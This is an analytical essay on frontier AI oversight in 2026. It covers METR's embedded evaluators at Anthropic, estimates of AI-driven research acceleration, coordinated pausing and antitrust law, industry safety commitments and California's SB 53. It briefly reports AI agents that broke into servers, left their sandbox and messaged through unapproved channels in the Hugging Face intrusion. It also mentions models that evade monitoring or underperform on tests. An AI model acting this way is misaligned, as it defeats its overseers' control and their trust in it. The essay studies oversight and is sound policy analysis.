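In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access. He wanted them to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training of models and the finished products. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, sets out the terms in some detail, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's own post.

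| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Staff | Employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk |
| Data and models | Desks, company laptops, and internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
| Funding | Evaluators must have no stake in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially |
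| Confidentiality | Binding agreements; METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether they were justified |
| Alerting a board or government | Press accounts mention no such right |
| Ending the arrangement | Press accounts mention no grounds or notice period |

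Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with competing companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Zvi complains that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Withholding the architecture should matter little for many triggers. For example, evaluators can see from the logs that an agent broke into a server without knowing the model's architecture, but they might need it to judge whether a new kind of model can plan without writing its reasoning down.

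The last two rows matter more. METR can warn the public by publishing, but a report takes time to write and Anthropic can review it for redactions first, so an evaluator who finds a model escaping needs to know whom to call. And if Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, METR has to consider whether reporting an unwelcome finding could cost it future access.

Anthropic works with other evaluators on more restrictive terms. Organisations in its lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier.

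OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access soon after Amodei did. In mid-October UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described Altman's offer as a promise. By then OpenAI had hosted two short projects. In one, METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating the Hugging Face intrusion but could not query the model involved. The other, the pilot review that found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, took one employee from each organisation three weeks, according to METR. Both projects were useful, but a developer that agrees to outside scrutiny one project at a time can choose when to invite it.

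### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's most important findings about Anthropic so far came from a separate project. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also had test scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

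The main measurement used an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking the other evidence into account, METR estimated that overall improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

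These figures are quite sensitive to method. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a different method. He argued that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had left in the public version.

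Outsiders can't settle that argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this project, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That defence is reasonable, since a safety report that sped up every other laboratory would defeat its own purpose. But readers then have to take METR's word for the conclusion, so METR's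 independence matters a great deal.

The embedded team's October terms look better on this point, because they limit redactions to set categories. The November study does not show how those terms will work. Much of what Anthropic removed concerned the causes of the speed-up, and it is unclear how much of that the new categories would cover.

### A disputed threshold

On the same day, 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It disputed the company's view that those models had not reached its early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had.

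Anthropic wrote in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it ran the company's private numbers. The statement was true, but the measurement was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a company that wanted an early warning would hardly have relied on the difference.

The threshold's wording also leaves room for honest disagreement. Anthropic's definition compares progress both with the company's fastest earlier rate and with what it would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the gain. Without AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed, so AI has sped it up by a factor of only about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). If progress has tripled and AI's share of the gain is the same, the factor is about 2.1 (3 / 1.4). METR's range therefore includes values on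 both sides of the threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

METR's review did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, because under the company's policy only its own finding that it has crossed a threshold can trigger the associated duties. McCandlish promised a company report on the pace of progress and on where Anthropic stood under its policy. Rodriguez reports that soon afterwards Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and its expectations for its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications.

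The policy treats a model that brings dramatic acceleration as "highly capable", so that admission means Anthropic must now get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on it. The company's duty to delay development still applies only in the competitive situations described earlier. Rodriguez wants the company to do what it had said it would do by this point, including building security that could stop the best-resourced hackers, but the policy only recommends that standard to the industry.

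Anthropic may have changed its mind because of METR's publication, but it could also have done so because of newer models alone. METR's verdict on the July models also came late, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A team with continuous access should be able to raise a doubt much sooner.

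### Seeing, publishing, advising and stopping

An outsider may be able to see a developer's records, publish what they show, advise the developer, or stop the work, but having one of these powers does not guarantee having the others.

| Arrangement | See | Publish | Advise | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | With Anthropic's approval | Yes | No |
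| METR's November study and review | Extensive internal data | Conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Yes | No |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Almost what internal risk assessors see | Yes, with redactions in set categories | Yes | No |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The monitoring system, for three weeks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports | No known right | Can demand an outside review | No general power |
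| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety information given to directors | No known right | Yes | Can halt releases |

OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but it sees much less than the evaluators with the most access, who cannot stop anything. Oversight bodies also don't always use their powers. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

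Other industries have combined these powers. American law forbids a slaughterhouse to operate without a federal inspector present, so the inspector can stop the line by leaving. Charnock and colleagues propose much weaker powers for now. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or a body such as the Trust. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. As the practice matures, evaluators could also take the worst unresolved cases to a government. The company would find the advice harder to ignore but could still reject it.

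There are good reasons not to let an evaluator stop work directly. METR is uncertain about its own estimate, and a mistaken halt could be very expensive. Charnock and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and they would surely do so more if a careless remark could shut down their project. A developer could instead promise to treat a model as having crossed a threshold once its evaluator finds that plausible, and to keep doing so until the developer can show otherwise. Under such a promise, METR's review would have been enough to trigger Anthropic's duties.

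### Whether METR is independent

METR can do this work only while companies give it access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a wider concern among researchers that leading laboratories can influence outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. The companies also give METR free use of their models.

There are personal ties as well. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on if-then commitments, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then helped to run, recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. These ties show how small the field is, but they aren't evidence that anyone has slanted a finding. An auditor with similar links to a bank would have to disclose them and might have to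 step aside.

METR's record is the best reply. It does not accept compensation for its evaluations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one company's favour. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. In its May review of the February Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and objected that a staff survey the company had cited was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about overall risk. It then disputed the August report while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

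This is good evidence against simple favouritism, but weaker evidence against subtler pressure, such as an evaluator's reluctance to investigate something that might damage relations with the company staff they work beside. It also reflects well on Anthropic that it invited METR back after the criticism, which another company might not do.

METR's team may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, get bigger teams of resident examiners whose members rotate. Six people reading everything employees send them will have little time to design their own tests.

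Rotating evaluators would make them less likely to grow too close to their hosts, but they would lose some of the familiarity with a developer's systems that makes embedding useful. More people would also learn the developer's secrets. If six posts changed hands every six months, 24 people would fill those posts over two years. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less disruptive safeguard, which is to have colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings.

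Pooled funding would help most with evaluators who charge for their work. If developers paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the evaluators, no company could choose a lenient one or save money by dismissing a strict one. METR takes no fees, so in its case the body's power to assign evaluators would matter more than the money. A licensing authority could set minimum standards of skill and independence, and could revoke the licences of evaluators who missed obvious problems. If the standards were too strict, however, hardly anyone would qualify, because most people who understand these systems have worked for or alongside the developers.

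Each of these schemes fails if a developer can refuse to take part or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that legislation on frontier AI provide for embedded evaluators. If lawmakers agreed, a developer could no longer remove its evaluators by withdrawing an invitation.

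## Agreements among rivals, from Seoul to the White House accord

A developer that believes its evaluators' warnings may still continue development because it expects its rivals to. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

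### Why neither company pauses first

Suppose that two companies, A and B, are equally close to building a dangerous model, and that each can either pause for six months or continue. The table shows what each company gains, in billions of dollars, counting both its profits and the value it puts on safety. (All the figures are invented.)

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gains 6, B gains 6 | A loses 4, B gains 10 |
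| A continues | A gains 10, B loses 4 | A gains 2, B gains 2 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to a race. But if B pauses, A gets 10 by continuing and 6 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and loses 4 by pausing. A will therefore continue whatever it expects B to do. B will reason the same way, so each ends up with 2 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied the term to the AI companies after the Hugging Face intrusion.

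Now suppose both companies sign an agreement to pause, and a company that breaks it pays a penalty, F. If A expects B to pause, A gets 10 − F by cheating and 6 by pausing, so any penalty above 4 is enough to deter A from cheating. If A expects B to cheat, A gets 2 − F by cheating and −4 by pausing, so the penalty has to be above 6. With a penalty of 5, the agreement holds only if each company trusts the other to pause. If only half of all breaches are detected, the thresholds double to 8 and 12.

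Quick detection can do the work of a penalty. Suppose that B resumes work as soon as it discovers that A is cheating, and that A has by then cheated for a fraction d of the pause. If gains build up evenly, A gets

10d + 2(1 − d) = 2 + 8d

which is less than 6 as long as d is below one half. B would therefore have to catch A within the first three months of a six-month pause. In practice it might have much less time, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could turn a few secret weeks into a lasting lead.

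Anthropic described a conditional promise of this kind in June 2026, when, according to Felstead, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But the table assumes both companies want a joint pause. A company that thinks the danger is small, or expects to win the race, may value one at less than 2, and then it won't sign however good the verification is.

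### A model of voluntary commitments with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied the same problem with an evolutionary model, in which teams tend to copy the most successful strategies. Two teams race for a large prize. Each can take precautions, at a cost, or skip them and move s times as fast. A team that skips them has probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything it has won.

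When the prize is very large, it outweighs the cost of working safely. Two careless teams then finish s times as fast as two careful ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r, so carelessness is better for them collectively when s(1 − r) is greater than 1, or r is below 1 − 1/s. But teams in the model drift towards carelessness whenever r is below 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless team that races a careful one takes the whole prize. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, they skip precautions at any risk up to 78 per cent, although above 33 per cent both would do better if both were careful.

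Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other, before a race, to work safely. A team could keep the promise, break it or decline to make it. In one version of the model, a team that kept its promise could slow down a partner that cheated, but this also slowed the team itself. In another, an outside institution punished cheats. Both versions made careless work less common where interests conflicted. Punishing all carelessness had suppressed risk-taking even when the risk was low enough to be worthwhile, but the promises avoided this problem because a team that wanted to take such risks could decline to sign. Some cheating persisted when punishing it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

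The result supports sanctions for broken promises, but a disaster in the model hurts only the careless team, so the model leaves out the main reason for wanting a pause. It also has many pairs of teams racing repeatedly and learning from the results, whereas AI companies may get only one race to superintelligence. Teams that sign an agreement in the model race carelessly against any team that doesn't. That threat makes refusing less attractive in the model, but among real developers a single refusal could set everyone racing.

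### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes what a joint promise might require. Developers would first test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, hold back similar models, restrict access to any already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer would contain its model, find out why it had failed, and add safeguards. Work would resume only when the model met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it had failed.

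The scheme comes in four versions.

| Version | What binds developers | Who monitors them | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
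| Legal requirement | Legislation | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and that a legal requirement should eventually follow. They did not settle how dangerous a test result must be to start a pause, or which models count as similar. Both gaps would have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under such a scheme, the announcement might have obliged Anthropic, Google and Meta to stop work on similar models, though each could have argued that its own model was too different to count.

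Breaches would also be hard to detect. Auditors may test a different model from the one customers use. Alaga and Schuett point out that OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one its auditors had examined. A cloud provider could check for this by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, but every update changes the fingerprint. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests, which is a reason to keep some of the questions secret.

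A joint pause also gives companies a new way to hurt each other. A leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its rivals back, and a trailing one could do so to catch up. Requiring an auditor to confirm the triggering result would make this harder, and so would employees willing to report the deception.

Restarting development may be the hardest part. Developers whose models passed will want to restart before the one whose model failed, and they have a financial reason to judge the remedy adequate. If they spend the pause improving their methods on small models, they may advance rapidly as soon as it ends. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so allowing only safety work would not entirely stop progress in capabilities. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for such work.

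Developers could coordinate to some extent without a joint decision. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that developers, cloud companies and government agencies file if-then plans with a public authority. A plan might say what a company would do if a model copied itself out of its developer's control but could not improve itself. A company that failed to act when its trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing once they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay. In the two-company example, seeing each other's plans would help most when the penalty is between 4 and 6, because in that range each company will pause only if it expects the other to.

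### What competition law allows

Han and colleagues expected ordinary contracts to enforce safety agreements. Among competitors, however, the contract itself may be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as illegal per se.

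The safety argument could fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that signed could still face years in court, and triple damages if it lost. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

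The antitrust risk depends on the form of the scheme. Felstead sees little danger in purely voluntary pausing, because a breach of Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. A prosecutor would use the terms that make a pause credible, such as notice, verification and penalties, to prove that an agreement existed.

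Other kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, a court would look far more favourably on a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable than on a promise to slow down together. Companies can probably also share technical warnings about an attack or a flaw. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

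Even for security work, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies, according to Just Security. In October 2026, the AI companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the bid "moat-digging" because he suspected the companies of wanting protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that pacing would help large companies at the expense of newcomers.

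The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies would gain if they could lawfully agree to slow down and new entrants faced the same limits. But the officials' main alternative does not solve the problem in the payoff table. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. His argument holds for ordinary defects, which a company can fix by itself, but less so for a race in which each company fears that taking time to be careful will let a competitor get ahead. A narrow exemption could cover only pauses that an independent evaluator triggers and a government agency supervises, and could exclude any discussion of prices or customers. If a statute required the pause, the companies would hardly need an exemption, because they would be obeying the law.

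Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Under Article 101(3), however, an agreement can escape the ban if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate it. Companies would thus have a defence unavailable in an American per se case, but they would have to prove all four points, and it would be awkward to argue that stopping work promotes technical progress. A short pause after a specific finding would have a better chance of qualifying than an open-ended one.

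### Three sets of joint promises

Developers have signed several joint promises with governments, but these mostly avoid the legal problem by not making one company's conduct depend on another's.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promises | Test models before release, protect weights, report publicly | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Monitor models, check them internally and externally, report to a board committee |
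| Trigger for stopping | None | Risks that a company cannot keep below its own thresholds | None |
| Deadline | None | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The 2023 commitments were broad and easy to accept, covering eight subjects that included security testing, protection of unreleased weights and research on risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may guard its weights well without describing how, so the study measures openness at least as much as conduct. But the main purpose of a joint promise is to reassure rivals, which undisclosed conduct cannot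 do.

The Seoul commitments were much closer to if-then commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. It also had to publish its framework before the next summit, in Paris. Twelve of the 20 companies published one around that deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. The other eight were still missing from METR's comparison in December 2025.

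Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks within days of the summit, which suggests that a shared deadline works when the task is easy and anyone can see whether a company has done it. The promise to stop is harder to keep, and compliance is much harder to check. Each company also sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's 2026 statement that it could not commit to its recommended safeguards unilaterally is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, but nobody had the power to hold it to that commitment.

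The third agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is usually called the White House accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, after meeting President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and AI Central's critical newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* describe its four points. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and give an internal team enough power to ensure models do not hack into systems. It should also submit to an independent outside auditor and have a board committee oversee these controls and review reports on them.

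The four points would be a sensible basis for a stronger agreement, but the text does not specify what a company must do if its auditor finds a misaligned model. It is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and names no auditor, deadline or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". In the inequality from the start, this makes P zero and leaves only R, the reputation a company saves by keeping its word. Even R may be small, because a promise this general is hard to break visibly.

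Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Its text acknowledges that the measures might later become law. AI Central sees this as an attempt by the signatories to write rules they already meet. If AI Central is right, the rules would at least bind the signatories as well as their smaller rivals.

Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That may satisfy the accord's call for an outside auditor, but earning an average of $200 million a year from Anthropic gives Accenture a strong reason to keep it happy.

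### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposal

According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, two months before the accord. Their request was more ambitious than the accord. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

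The statement argued that AI companies may soon automate their own research, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to coordinate. As The Decoder pointed out, it did not call for a pause. Some signatories wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. The statement is good evidence that many people at rival companies would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But it asked only for the ability to slow down, so people could sign it without agreeing on when to slow down.

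In September Amodei went further and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. According to Holland & Knight, the limits might apply to the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The same day, Altman and Elon Musk backed the call to pace progress.

Amodei distinguished pacing from a halt. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but he thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. A slower pace may be easier for a company to accept than a full stop, but it is harder to verify,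 because an evaluator can more easily tell whether a training run has stopped than whether a company is letting its models do too much of its research. Amodei also acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support, and suggested mediation or antitrust waivers.

### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to set a common limit. Developers would promise not to exceed certain levels of capability until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

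A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that came next in a test text, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N), with n = N

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

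OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. It would also probably be harder for a model to deliberately underperform on perplexity than on the capability tests discussed earlier, because the initial stage of training directly rewards good prediction.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki accepts two of the serious objections to the measure. The first is that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. For example, two models might both give a whole sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one divides the sentence into six tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 4 and 8, although they predicted it equally well. Laboratories could correct for this by using the same text and measuring prediction per character, but they would also have to keep the text out of their training data.

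The second objection is that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system by letting its model reason for longer. OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations as well. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Finally, perplexity measures only ability, so a low score would not show whether a model was deceiving its developers.

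Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed common limits in an essay on 30 November. They argued that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The first test should be whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That test is more directly related to misalignment than perplexity is, because a developer that cannot monitor its models may not notice when they act against its intentions.

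Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI also said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Its decision to publish its perplexity scores could help with that last problem if other companies do the same. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one, but he wants legislation to set the rules, while OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among laboratories.

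### The channel between the United States and China

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up during a pause were exaggerated, partly because pauses would be short and American export controls limited China's access to advanced chips. Their point about short pauses is weaker for limits meant to last a year or two. Amodei's third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. A warning sent through the channel could trigger a pause in the other country, but only if that country had decided beforehand how to respond.

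## California's SB 53 and other American law

No one enforces the joint promises that AI companies have made to governments, but a state law makes some of the companies' individual promises enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. A summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first such legislation in the country.

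### How a published framework becomes a legal duty

The statute applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier-model developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of using models in-house, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

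The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

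California's SB 53 leaves companies to set their own thresholds and safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, attributes this approach to the pace of AI, which changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Because companies design their own practices, SB 53 contains no general duty to pause, and a developer must stop only if its own framework requires it.

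Developers must review their frameworks every year. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It does not need anyone's consent, so it could still withdraw a promise to pause shortly before the trigger was met, as long as it published its reasons. The duty to give reasons should reduce the kind of unannounced changes that Zhu counted, although a company can justify a long revision in general terms without mentioning every promise it has weakened.

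The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaches any of these duties can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### Which incidents developers must report

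Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the definition concerns harm that has already happened. It covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

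The rest of the definition is a behaviour trigger for misalignment. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. The trigger is well chosen because it applies even if no one has been harmed, and it covers models that the public never sees. But the developer only has to file a report, and it makes the initial judgment about whether the risk has materially increased.

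*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the intrusion into Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. The injury clauses did not apply because nobody was hurt. It is less clear whether the deception clause applied. OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and exchanged messages through unapproved channels, and the company had set up the test to measure hacking, not deception. However, an agent can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have needed to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

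An earlier, stricter bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would probably have covered the event. Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed it. In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

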